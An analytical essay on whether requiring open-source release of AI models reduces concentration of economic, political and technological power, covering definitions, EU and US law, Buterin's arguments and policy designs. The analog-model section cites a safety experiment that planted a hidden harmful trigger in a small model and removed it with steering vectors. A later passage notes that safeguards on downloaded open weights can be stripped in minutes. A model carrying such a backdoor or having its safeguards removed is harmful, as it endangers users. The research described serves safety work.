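# Whether requiring open-source release reduces concentration of power in AI development

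## Open source, open weights and the kinds of power at stake

An open-source requirement obliges AI developers to publish their models, or makes publication a condition of some legal benefit. Supporters worry about concentration of power, in which a few actors can decide outcomes for many without effective checks. Training the most capable models takes specialised chips, data centres and electricity that few companies can afford, and a company that keeps its model private also decides who may use it and on what terms. One response is to support a powerful technology only if it is open source, a position the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has defended in essays. On this view, openness spreads power and information more evenly, regardless of its effect on the speed of progress.

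The idea of open source comes from software. Programmers change an ordinary program by editing its source code, so a company that publishes the code under a permissive licence gives outsiders most of what its own engineers had. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that the comparison with software is misleading for AI. An AI system has several parts, often controlled by different companies, and a developer can open one part while keeping another closed. The effect of a release requirement therefore depends on which parts it covers.

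### The parts of a model

A language model starts as a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. Training code runs the training data through this network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. They store what the model has learned, and most of its behaviour depends on them. A separate program, the inference code, applies the weights to a user's input to produce an answer.

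Anyone who downloads the weights and the inference code can run the model on their own hardware without asking the developer, and can keep running it after the developer has withdrawn it from sale. They can also fine-tune it, which means adapting it by training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Neither activity requires the original training data. Nobel and colleagues point out that the developer can no longer patch or recall the copies.

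Weights are less useful to someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. A researcher can test a downloaded model as often as she likes and examine its internal activity, but the weights don't show where a fact or a bias came from. Training code provides some of this information, since it shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training, and it lets others check or reuse the method. Access to the data lets outsiders inspect what the model was trained on. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset, a check that outsiders could not have run on a private one.

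To rebuild a model, an outsider needs the training code, the data or a close substitute for it, and enough computing power to repeat the training. The result still will not be an exact copy. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that even a system's creators have trouble replicating its training reliably.

A deployed product also has layers around the model that can be open or closed independently of the weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private but publishes their system prompts, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's tone and limits. Developers almost never publish usage logs or performance records. Nobel and colleagues looked at ten leading models and found none whose developer did.

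### From closed service to open source

The table shows the main steps between a closed service and full open source. The entries for Claude, Llama, Qwen and Nemotron are based on a survey by Nobel and colleagues, which describes the situation in February 2026. OLMo is among the models that passed a trial by volunteers working with the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

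| Step | Example | What the developer makes public | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Access through a chat page or programming interface | Use the model on the developer's terms |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Llama 4 (Meta) | Weights and inference code, with limits on use | Run and adapt the model within those limits |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Weights and inference code, with few conditions | Run, adapt and redistribute the model, also commercially |
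| Open weights with training code and some data | Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | The above, plus training code and part of the data | Study the training method and some of its inputs |
| Open source | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Weights, full code and detailed information on the data | Build a substantially equivalent model, given the computing power |

A developer can release a model's weights and still restrict their use through the licence. Meta has promoted Llama as open source, but it requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence, and it prohibits certain uses for everyone.

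Whether it may do so is disputed. The Open Source AI Definition 1.0, maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to anyone who advertises "open source weights". In the OSI's trial, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components or incompatible licences. The OSI does not treat these results as certifications. Qwen3 would fail by the same standard because Alibaba keeps its training code and data private.

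Many companies and governments use the term "open source" more loosely than the Open Source Initiative (OSI) does. According to Nobel and colleagues, the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan equates "open source" with "open weight". Critics call this "openwashing", because a company can gain a reputation for openness while withholding what outsiders need to scrutinise its model. The news site The Decoder reported that the OSI required much more information about data than most AI companies offer.

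Other critics think the OSI asks for too little. Its definition requires a description of all the training data but not the data itself, and they argue that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model from a description. The OSI replies that the law often allows a developer to train on data, such as medical records, that it may not share, and that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that developers who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data. That last point is convincing for people who want to adapt a model, but much less so for people who want to check what went into one. A requirement that aims to reduce information asymmetry, the gap between what a developer knows about its system and what others can verify, has to serve both groups.

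"Open weights" accurately describes a model whose parameters anyone can download, even if its code or data stay private. "Open source" describes a system that others can also study and rebuild.

### Economic, political and technological power

The claim that openness spreads power is hard to test without specifying which kind of power is meant. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to define openness, the power to decide what becomes open and on what conditions, and the power to build particular values into a model. These categories all concern the making of AI. The case for requiring release also involves other kinds of power, so it needs a broader set of categories.

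Economic power means market share and profit. A company has it when customers lack good alternatives, so it can raise prices or dictate terms. Political power is the ability to coerce people or to influence what the state does. Control over the technology means deciding which models get built, how they behave, and when they are changed or withdrawn. One kind of power can produce another, as when a rich company lobbies a legislature or a government orders a developer to alter its model, but each can also change without the others.

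DeepSeek's R1, for example, is a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The release therefore reduces DeepSeek's economic power over its own model. It does not reduce Beijing's political power over DeepSeek, which remains subject to Chinese law and content rules. Smith and colleagues cite reports that R1 does not discuss Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek gives up some control over the technology, since an outsider can try to retrain a downloaded copy to discuss such topics, but it still decides how to build the next model.

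Even on economic power alone, scholars disagree about what openness does. Some see free models as a way for leading firms to entrench themselves while profiting from other people's unpaid work. Others expect smaller firms and poorer countries to learn from open models and catch up. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, allows for both effects. He describes openness as a market strategy that large developers use to compete for technological leadership. He thinks this competition may spread useful technology to others, but he remains critical of the leaders' power. If he is right about the motive, companies will be most willing to publish where they lose little by it or strengthen their position.

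### Norms, voluntary releases and duties

Four arrangements can lead to the publication of a model, and they differ in who makes the final decision. Under a norm, people in a field expect one another to publish, and those who refuse lose standing. AI researchers have long shared software libraries, datasets and early models in this way. A voluntary release is a single developer's decision. Norms may influence it, but the developer chooses what to publish and when, and can stop.

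Companies change their policies on openness. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. OpenAI moved the other way and published an open-weight model in August 2025, after its chief executive said the company may have been on the wrong side of history. The Manhattan Institute complains that American releases are one-off events, so developers who build on them cannot plan ahead.

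A conditional duty to release applies only to those who accept a benefit in exchange. Nobody has to use copyleft software, for example, but a programmer who distributes a modified version must release it on the same terms. A government could attach a similar condition to research money or public contracts, and the Manhattan Institute would attach one to an exemption from antitrust law. An unconditional duty would require every developer covered by the law to publish. Such a law would still need a release trigger, the event that activates the duty, such as the sale of a model or the passing of a set time.

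These differences affect how much we can learn from experience so far. Most evidence about open models comes from voluntary releases by companies that had reasons to think publishing would benefit them. A legal duty would mainly change the behaviour of companies that had decided against releasing their models. Those models might be more valuable or more dangerous, and the companies would have a motive to comply as narrowly as they could. Advocates of openness also disagree about compulsion. At a workshop that Smith and colleagues held with participants from several sectors, a main point of tension was whether openness should be mandatory or conditional.

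### The law in late 2026

As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have a general requirement that developers release their AI models. The evidence for this is strongest for the European Union and for federal proposals in the United States. Narrower requirements may exist elsewhere, such as in the terms of public grants.

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open models but does not require anyone to release a model openly. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the first two duties do not apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if its weights and information on its architecture and use are public.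 Non-EU providers of such models also do not need a representative in the Union. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

The European Commission (2025) has issued non-binding guidelines on which licences qualify. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to get extra permission, so one like Llama's would fail. Providers may not charge for access, but they may sell optional services alongside the model. Unlike the OSI, the Commission does not require training code and accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that threaten public safety or fundamental rights. A model can therefore count as open source under EU law without meeting the OSI's definition.

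The exemptions also do not cover the models that matter most for concentration of power, those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A company at the frontier therefore gains no relief from these duties by publishing its model. Smaller developers mainly get less paperwork, which is unlikely to persuade a company whose revenue depends on keeping its model closed.

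American bills would mostly require companies to disclose information about their models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require companies that train frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). California's AB 2013 already requires developers to summarise their training data, and a company could comply with both measures without releasing any model weights.

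Congress is considering federal power to block the release of AI models rather than to require it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would grant this power. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a narrower draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under that draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

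Supporters of open models have spent much of 2026 defending the freedom to publish. Slater (2026) reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter that summer supporting open-weight AI and urging policymakers to choose targeted measures over sweeping restrictions. In California, open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to amend bills that assumed a single company would control a product after its release.

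## The argument for supporting a technology only if it is open source

In *I support it only if it's open source*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues about what everyone else should expect of developers, whereas companies that defend open models mostly want to keep their freedom to publish. He addresses people who fear that new technologies will strengthen those who are already powerful, and he separates two versions of this fear. The first is unequal access, with life-extension treatments or genetic enhancement reaching only the rich. The second is that manufacturers will use products against their buyers by collecting data, hiding side effects or making it hard to switch to a rival. Buterin has this second fear about smart homes, and would rather give up voice-controlled lights than stream his private life to Google or Apple.

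Most of the essay's examples come from biotechnology and consumer goods. Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general, with a few exceptions, including superintelligent AI. His argument is therefore a general one for openness, and it needs to be tested separately on AI.

### A third option beside faster and slower

People who argue about a risky technology usually want it developed faster or slower. Buterin proposes a third position, supporting its development only if it is open source. He accepts that openness could speed up development or slow it down, since it lets people build on each other's work but rules out many ways of making money. He bases his case on four other effects.

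The first is access to use. Anyone in any country can use an open design, although they still pay the cost of making each item. Buterin thinks many proprietary products are cheap to make but expensive to buy because high development costs deter most rivals. He considers this clearly true of drugs. If the design is public, other manufacturers can compete and push the price towards the cost of production.

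An open design also lets people anywhere join the supply chain as producers. The entrepreneur Magatte Wade has complained about aid to Africa on the grounds that people who receive finished products for free do not learn to make them. Buterin regards the skills people gain by producing a technology as the best guarantee of lasting prosperity.

Third, openness lets outsiders verify that a product is what its seller claims and look for hidden harms. Buterin adds that the process behind a product should ideally be open too. Finally, openness prevents vendor lock-in. A manufacturer cannot disable an open product remotely or make it useless by going bankrupt, because the owner can repair it or pay someone else to do so.

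In AI, open weights provide only part of what Buterin wants. They prevent lock-in, and they let people use a model if they can pay for the computing. Unlike a pill, which is cheap to copy, a model uses chips and electricity for every answer. Verifiability and the ability to produce models also depend on the training code and data.

In the essay's chart, the option of building a technology only if it is open covers a wider area than the alternatives, because he is less certain how much progress it would bring and how much concentration of power it would prevent. He still expects it to be a good tradeoff on average.

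Buterin has since applied similar reasoning to AI. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him contrasting choosing a positive direction with "undifferentiated acceleration". In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Buterin considers the possibility that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution without replacing everything people do. In that case, he writes, it is natural to want all of humanity to share it, so that a small group in one country cannot decide who gets first-class access.

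### From a norm to a mandate

The August 2025 essay proposes a norm of withdrawing support from closed projects. Buterin goes further in *Balance of power*, from December 2025. He proposes to "mandate more diffusion", meaning the spread of knowledge and capability from leaders to followers, and suggests a tax on proprietary products.

A mandate is harder to justify than a norm. A norm can do some good even if only a few developers respond to it, and its supporters can make exceptions as they go. Advocates of a mandate have to show that releases by reluctant companies would bring the same benefits as voluntary ones.

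Copyleft lies between the two, because it binds only those who choose to build on someone else's work. Buterin began to favour it in July 2025, after long preferring permissive licences, which let anyone reuse code with almost no conditions. He explains in *Why I used to prefer permissive licenses and now favor copyleft* that he wanted as many people as possible to use his work, and he knew that many companies would not publish their own code. He also dislikes copyright in principle, and a permissive licence comes close to having none.

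Copyleft uses copyright law to enforce sharing. Linus Torvalds released Linux under a copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), so the software company Red Hat has to share the source code of its commercial version. It therefore earns its money from services. A stricter licence, the AGPL, extends this duty to developers who only run a modified program as an online service. This matters for AI because companies usually offer closed models as online services.

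Buterin switched to supporting copyleft for three reasons. First, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Huawei now publish open-source software, so he thinks it has become realistic to press businesses to share. Second, his own industry, cryptocurrency, had become "more competitive and mercenary", as quoted in The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025). He no longer expected developers to publish out of niceness and wanted to add the "hard power" of sharing some code only with those who share theirs. Third, the economist Glen Weyl's work convinced him that strict property rights are not the best policy where size brings disproportionate gains.

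Buterin compares copyleft with government measures that spread technology, such as the EU's common charger rule, China's technology-transfer rules and American restrictions on non-compete agreements. He approves of spreading technology but thinks governments tend to favour ways of doing so that suit local political and business interests. Copyleft applies the same condition to everyone. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies* quotes him calling it a "broad-based and neutral way of incentivizing diffusion".

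However, a company that accepts open source may still reject copyleft. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported on an older talk by a copyleft supporter, who complained that companies had embraced free software but opposed copyleft licensing. He said that programmers were producing less copyleft software, and that developers had told him nobody would fund it. Buterin thinks the incentive matters most for developers who might either open their work or keep it closed. A leading AI company that can write its own code and train its own models may be able to ignore the shared pool unless it contains something the company cannot replace.

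### Why a leader's advantage can grow

Weyl starts with goods that are cheaper to provide to many people at once. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model and can then produce each answer for a fraction of a cent. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of producing an answer, the company never recovers the $100 million. It can charge more only if it faces little competition. Foresight Institute's *Social Technology for a Political Economy of Increasing Returns* reports Weyl's conclusion that profit-seeking under these conditions ends in monopoly or bankruptcy. His examples are Microsoft in the 1990s and an open-source project with no money to pay its contributors.

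Siddarth, Prewitt and Weyl argue in *Beyond Public and Private* that technological development brings more and more goods into this category, which exposes vital infrastructure to private capture, and that AI accelerates the process. RadicalxChange (2019), an organisation that Weyl founded, lists both monopoly and a failure to make the necessary upfront investment among the possible results. Compulsory openness could reduce monopoly but worsen underinvestment.

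Buterin reasons that if one party has twice the resources of another and can make more than twice the progress, it might have 2.02 times as much a year later, and the ratio will keep rising. He concludes that some degree of openness is the only way to avoid a world in which one entity controls everything. He gives no formula, and the algebra and figures below extend his example but are not his.

Let R be a party's resources, and suppose they grow each year according to this rule:

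yearly gain = a × R^b

Here a sets the pace of growth and b measures returns to scale. Dividing the gain by R gives the growth rate, a × R^(b−1). If b equals 1, everyone grows at the same rate and the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If b is above 1, the leader grows at a higher rate, so its relative lead widens. If b is below 1, the follower gradually catches up.

Now let the follower start with 1 and the leader with 2. The follower grows by 10%, to 1.1, so a is 0.1. For the ratio to reach 2.02, the leader must end the year with 2.02 × 1.1 = 2.222. The leader has then gained 0.222, or 2.22 times as much as the follower. Since 2^b must equal 2.22, b is about 1.15.

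To keep the ratio at 2, the follower would need half of 2.222, which is 1.111. It is short by about 0.011, or 1.1% of the starting gap, and has to gain that amount through diffusion. The leader loses nothing in this calculation, because someone who shares knowledge still has it.

The second column of the table keeps b the same but lets the follower double each year.

| | Follower grows by 10% | Follower doubles |
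|---|---|---|
| Follower after one year | 1.1 | 2 |
| Leader after one year | 2.222 | 4.22 |
| Ratio of leader to follower | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| What the follower needs to hold the ratio at 2 | 1.111 | 2.11 |
| Yearly transfer, as a share of the starting gap | 1.1% | 11% |

Faster growth therefore requires faster diffusion, even if returns to scale do not change. Without any transfer, the ratio would reach about 2.2 after ten years of the slower growth and about 2.8 after five years of the faster growth.

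In the faster case, the ratio between the leader and the follower keeps rising even though the follower is always exactly one year behind. Similarly, the gap in resources or capability between closed and open models could widen even if open models stayed a fixed number of months behind.

The argument depends on b being above 1, which means that research spending must lead to better models, more revenue and further spending at a more than proportional rate. High fixed costs do not guarantee this. A large company may pay less per customer and still find that doubling its research budget brings less than twice the progress. Buterin does not estimate b for any industry. The formula also treats resources as a single quantity, although a company cannot instantly turn money into chips or experienced staff.

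### The argument in five premises

Buterin does not number his premises, but the essays together rely on five:

1. Returns to scale favour whoever is ahead.
2. Control over technology spreads to followers less readily than it used to.
3. Open release restores that spread.
4. Spreading a capability also spreads power.
5. A simple rule lasts better than a clever institution.

Without intervention, power would concentrate because of growing returns and weaker diffusion. Whether open release helps depends on what developers publish, and its effect on power depends on who controls the chips, data centres and customers. Buterin favours openness over a more targeted remedy because he prefers simple rules. If he is wrong to prefer them, concentration may still be a problem, but openness is no longer the obvious remedy.

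### Whether scale favours the leading AI company

High training costs give large AI companies the kind of advantage Weyl describes, but no single company appears to be gaining a decisive lead. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and was three points behind on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis.

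These scores are evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but they are compatible with a small group doing so together. In the growth formula, two companies of equal size stay level while both draw ahead of smaller rivals. One set of scores also provides little evidence about the trend.

Having more resources has not determined which companies lead either. Google and Meta had far larger revenues than OpenAI and Anthropic when the latter two built their positions in language models. Large organisations can suffer from diseconomies of scale, which are disadvantages that grow with size. Buterin thinks these once kept large organisations in check by making them expensive to manage and slow to meet local needs, but that digital technology has weakened both limits.

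AI fits his description fairly well. A company can offer the same model in a new country without building a large local organisation, and the model may already handle the local language. But AI companies need more chips and electricity as usage grows, so they face physical limits that ordinary software companies mostly avoid. These limits help followers only if they constrain the leader more. A chip shortage may do the opposite, because the richest buyer can outbid everyone else. The record of Google and Meta suggests that size still has disadvantages, but not that they are large enough to stop a few companies from dominating.

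In the November 2026 essay, Buterin also describes a race among several contenders. He criticises "plan C", a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which safety-minded companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safer. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warns that if several groups adopted the plan they would end up racing each other, and that countries could come to depend on a small group of leading firms. This worry requires only that scale favours a few companies over everyone else, which the evidence supports better than the idea that one company will eventually control everything.

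### Whether diffusion has weakened

In the copyleft essay, Buterin explains why small advantages did not grow without limit in the past. Skilled people took ideas with them when they changed employers or countries, poorer countries caught up by trading with richer ones, and industrial spies stole company secrets.

He then lists several trends that threaten this balance. Faster innovation increases the amount of diffusion that followers need, as the calculation above shows. Political instability makes it more dangerous to fall behind, since a powerful state or company is more likely to use coercion. He argues that closed products reduce diffusion directly. Buyers used to be able to take a machine apart and learn how it worked, but now a company can let people use a product while keeping the ability to modify and control it.

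Closed AI services such as Claude are a good example, since access to them has spread much further than control over them.

It is less clear that knowledge has stopped spreading. Buterin himself says that AI and cryptocurrency rely on open source more than any earlier industry did. The similar scores of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that leading companies quickly learn each other's methods or discover them independently. But this does little for outsiders if it happens only among a few firms.

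The gap between closed and open models appears to be wide in late 2026, though the evidence is limited. Zvi mentions in passing in *AI #197* that closed models from American companies have a large lead in capability. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports figures for one skill, offensive hacking. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. The model scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models.

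These figures are a poor measure of how far knowledge has spread because, as iProUP also reports, Moonshot deliberately limited K3's offensive abilities during training. Even so, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model until June. A gap at one moment also cannot show that diffusion has weakened, which would take comparable measurements over several years. Buterin's premise convincingly describes how companies keep control of their products, but it remains unproven for the underlying knowledge.

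### Whether openness is a simple rule

Buterin calls open source the strongest possible Schelling point for developing technology without concentrating wealth, power and information. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people converge on because it stands out, even if they cannot communicate. For example, two strangers who have to find each other in New York might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. Similarly, people who disagree about which dangers of a technology matter most could all demand that it be open source.

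Buterin accepts that someone could try to design an institution that separates harmful uses from beneficial ones. But he expects a guarantee of openness to last longer because the public can easily understand it, and he doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist.

In ordinary software, the rule is fairly clear because the Open Source Definition lists the conditions a licence must meet, including a ban on discriminating between fields of use. Some programmers who share their work dislike that condition. Muni Town's *Open Source Power*, for example, expresses a wish to make software available to everyone except giant corporations and Nazis, which the definition does not allow. Both sides know what the rule requires, but they disagree about whether it is right.

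People also disagree about what "open source" means for AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the European Commission ask for different things, and the White House treats open weights as sufficient. Even organisations that favour openness have disputed the label. In 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, published OpenMDW, a licence for AI models, and the licence's website described it as open source. On License-discuss (2025), an OSI mailing list, Brian Behlendorf questioned this description because he had seen no attempt to have the OSI review the licence. Steve Winslow replied that he and his colleagues planned to submit it, probably soon.

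A simpler test is whether a model's weights can be downloaded, which anyone can check. But a rule based on that test would give up much of the verifiability and access to production that Buterin wants. A rule that also required the release of training code and data would serve his aims better, but only specialists could tell whether a developer had complied.

An easily recognised rule, or Schelling point, helps those who already want to coordinate, but it does not stop a company from abandoning the rule when its interests change, as Meta's growing caution about openness suggests.

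Buterin's proposals for AI have also become more complicated. iProUP reports that in October 2026 he supported Moonshot's decision to leave advanced offensive cyber capabilities out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. He argued that restricting what a model can be used for is much less serious than restricting who can use it. According to EconoTimes, he has also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions, making it harder for one organisation to control the complete set.

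Such a sandbox is much closer to a clever institution than to a simple rule. It is consistent with the August 2025 essay, which listed superintelligent AI among its exceptions. But concentration of power matters most for the most capable models, and for those Buterin no longer relies on openness alone.

Turning the norm into law would complicate it further. People can share a norm that AI should be open without settling every borderline case, but a legislature has to specify which models and components the law covers, and a regulator or court has to decide whether each developer has complied. A release requirement would therefore depend on the judgement of public authorities, and Buterin hoped a simple norm would reduce that kind of dependence.

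## Ways to require release, and how developers could avoid them

Release requirements can differ in who must comply, what they must release, what triggers the duty and what happens if they refuse. The table compares six designs on these points. Only the analog-model and safe-harbour proposals have been set out in much detail. The entries for a fixed delay, copyleft and public money describe how such rules would typically work, but a legislature could write them differently.

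| Design | Who must comply | What they must release | Trigger | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog models | Laboratories that release frontier models | A small model distilled from the large one | One to three months after the large model's deployment | Fines, suspension of future releases, public notices |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Laboratories that claim the protection | Capable open-weight models | A set schedule, once a model passes an independent risk evaluation | Loss of the protection |
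| Tax on proprietary products | Companies that sell in the taxing country | Nothing, but openness lowers the tax | Sale | The full tax |
| Fixed delay | Developers above a size or capability threshold | The full model's weights, perhaps with code | A set time after training or launch | Fines or a sales ban |
| Copyleft | Anyone who builds on a covered work | The modified version | Distribution, or use in an online service | Loss of the licence and a possible lawsuit |
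| Public money | Recipients of grants or contracts | Whatever the money paid for | The end of the project or a set date | Repayment or loss of future funding |

### Small analog models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a much smaller "analog model". The laboratory would train the analog on the same data, with a similar architecture, and then distil the large model into it, which means training the analog to imitate the large model's outputs. The analog could have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need an analog with 5 to 50 billion. The laboratory would publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence, along with training or distillation scripts and a general description of the data. The scheme would be voluntary for a year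 and compulsory after that.

The aim is for outsiders to develop safety methods on the small model and for developers to apply them to the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They found a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, that almost eliminated the behaviour. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, adjustments carried over from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

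These results are encouraging, but the larger models had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models, and say regulators should keep testing whether the methods transfer and adjust the rule accordingly.

They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. This is probably too low, because they also note that the cost of training on the same data should rise in proportion to a model's size, which implies 0.5% to 5% of the large model's training cost. They expect savings from shared data preparation and infrastructure, but the laboratory still has to run all the data through the small model. For a $100 million training run, the analog would cost $500,000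 to $5 million, which a frontier laboratory could easily afford.

Laboratories may also object that an analog would expose trade secrets or take customers from their main product. Upadhyay and colleagues think the size cap, the delay and careful editing of the documentation would protect secrets, and that an analog would be too weak to compete. To limit misuse, they would require a security evaluation before each release. Because the mandate could distract legislators from other safety measures, they want policymakers to present it as an addition to those measures, and suggest that its success might build support for more.

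To show that openness need not hurt sales, they say Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its commercial service after releasing Llama. The comparison is weak because Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Llama was its main model rather than a reduced copy of a closed product. They also compare the mandate with American drug law, under which companies disclose information that helps others make generic versions after a patent expires. But a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, while an analog model is deliberately less capable.

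The cap on capability protects the laboratory's revenue, so the mandate would do little about its economic power. Its main target is information asymmetry.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's proposal from October 2026 would cover more capable models, but only those of companies that want antitrust protection. American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would let them cooperate on security threats, such as unauthorised distillation of their models by foreign companies, without risking a lawsuit for collusion. According to the institute's *New Policy Memo*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose requiring laboratories that claim this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent testing.

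The protection would be valuable to the laboratories. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Existing safe harbours offer only partial protection, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The issue became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together, because a court could treat an agreement among competitors to slow innovation as illegal. Laboratories would value a safe harbour more if it covered such agreements, so Congress could ask for more openness in return. But that safe harbour would also give laboratories more room to restrict competition.

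Gupta, Fuller and Speer present the trade as a limited intervention in the market. They accept that the released models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. They believe that a narrow range of models meets all three conditions.

The Manhattan Institute answers the objection that open models are inherently insecure by citing a US government evaluation, in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. This is a good answer for a business that fears outsiders will take over its AI agent, but it doesn't address people who remove the safeguards from their own copy, which Tech Policy Press reports can take only minutes. An independent evaluator would therefore have to test what a model can do without its safeguards.

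Cooperation among the laboratories could itself concentrate power. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. The trade might therefore increase competition among older and smaller models while weakening it among frontier models.

### Taxes, delays and conditions

Buterin's tax would let companies choose whether to release their technology. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* describes a tax that would be higher for more proprietary technology and zero for open-source technology. Buterin took the idea from the EU's carbon border adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions from making certain goods abroad. European producers already pay for their emissions, so the charge stops foreign competitors from gaining an advantage by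 polluting more. A similar tax on closed AI would apply to foreign sellers too, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

A tax on proprietary products would require measuring how proprietary each one is, which would be difficult. Emissions have a physical unit, but a tax authority would have no such unit for deciding how much to charge a company that publishes its weights and keeps its data private. Some companies would also pay the tax and keep their models closed if those models earned enough, so the government would collect revenue without the technology spreading any further.

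Buterin also supports diffusion without the developer's cooperation. Cryptonewz reports his interest in "adversarial interoperability", or building tools that connect to a platform without its owner's permission. Distilling a closed model without permission is comparable, since outsiders learn from a product that its owner wants to control. The Manhattan Institute's trade would make such distillation harder and replace it with releases that the laboratories plan themselves.

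Under a fixed-delay rule, a developer could sell a model exclusively for a set period before publishing it. The delay would have to be long enough to repay the training costs, but a model published after a long delay would add little to what competitors have already published. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading American closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities. These estimates are compatible with the large difference in hacking scores mentioned earlier, because a few months of fast progress can change scores a lot.

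If the estimates are right, a model published after a year would probably be weaker than open models already available. It would still help customers who still depended on that model when the developer withdrew it. A delay would also give evaluators more time. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, but frontier models may pose unfamiliar ones.

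A copyleft licence for model weights could require developers to publish their fine-tuned versions. With terms like the AGPL's, this could include versions offered only as an online service. The licence would not bind a laboratory that builds its own models from scratch, and it is unclear whether a model distilled from a copyleft model's answers would count as a modified version.

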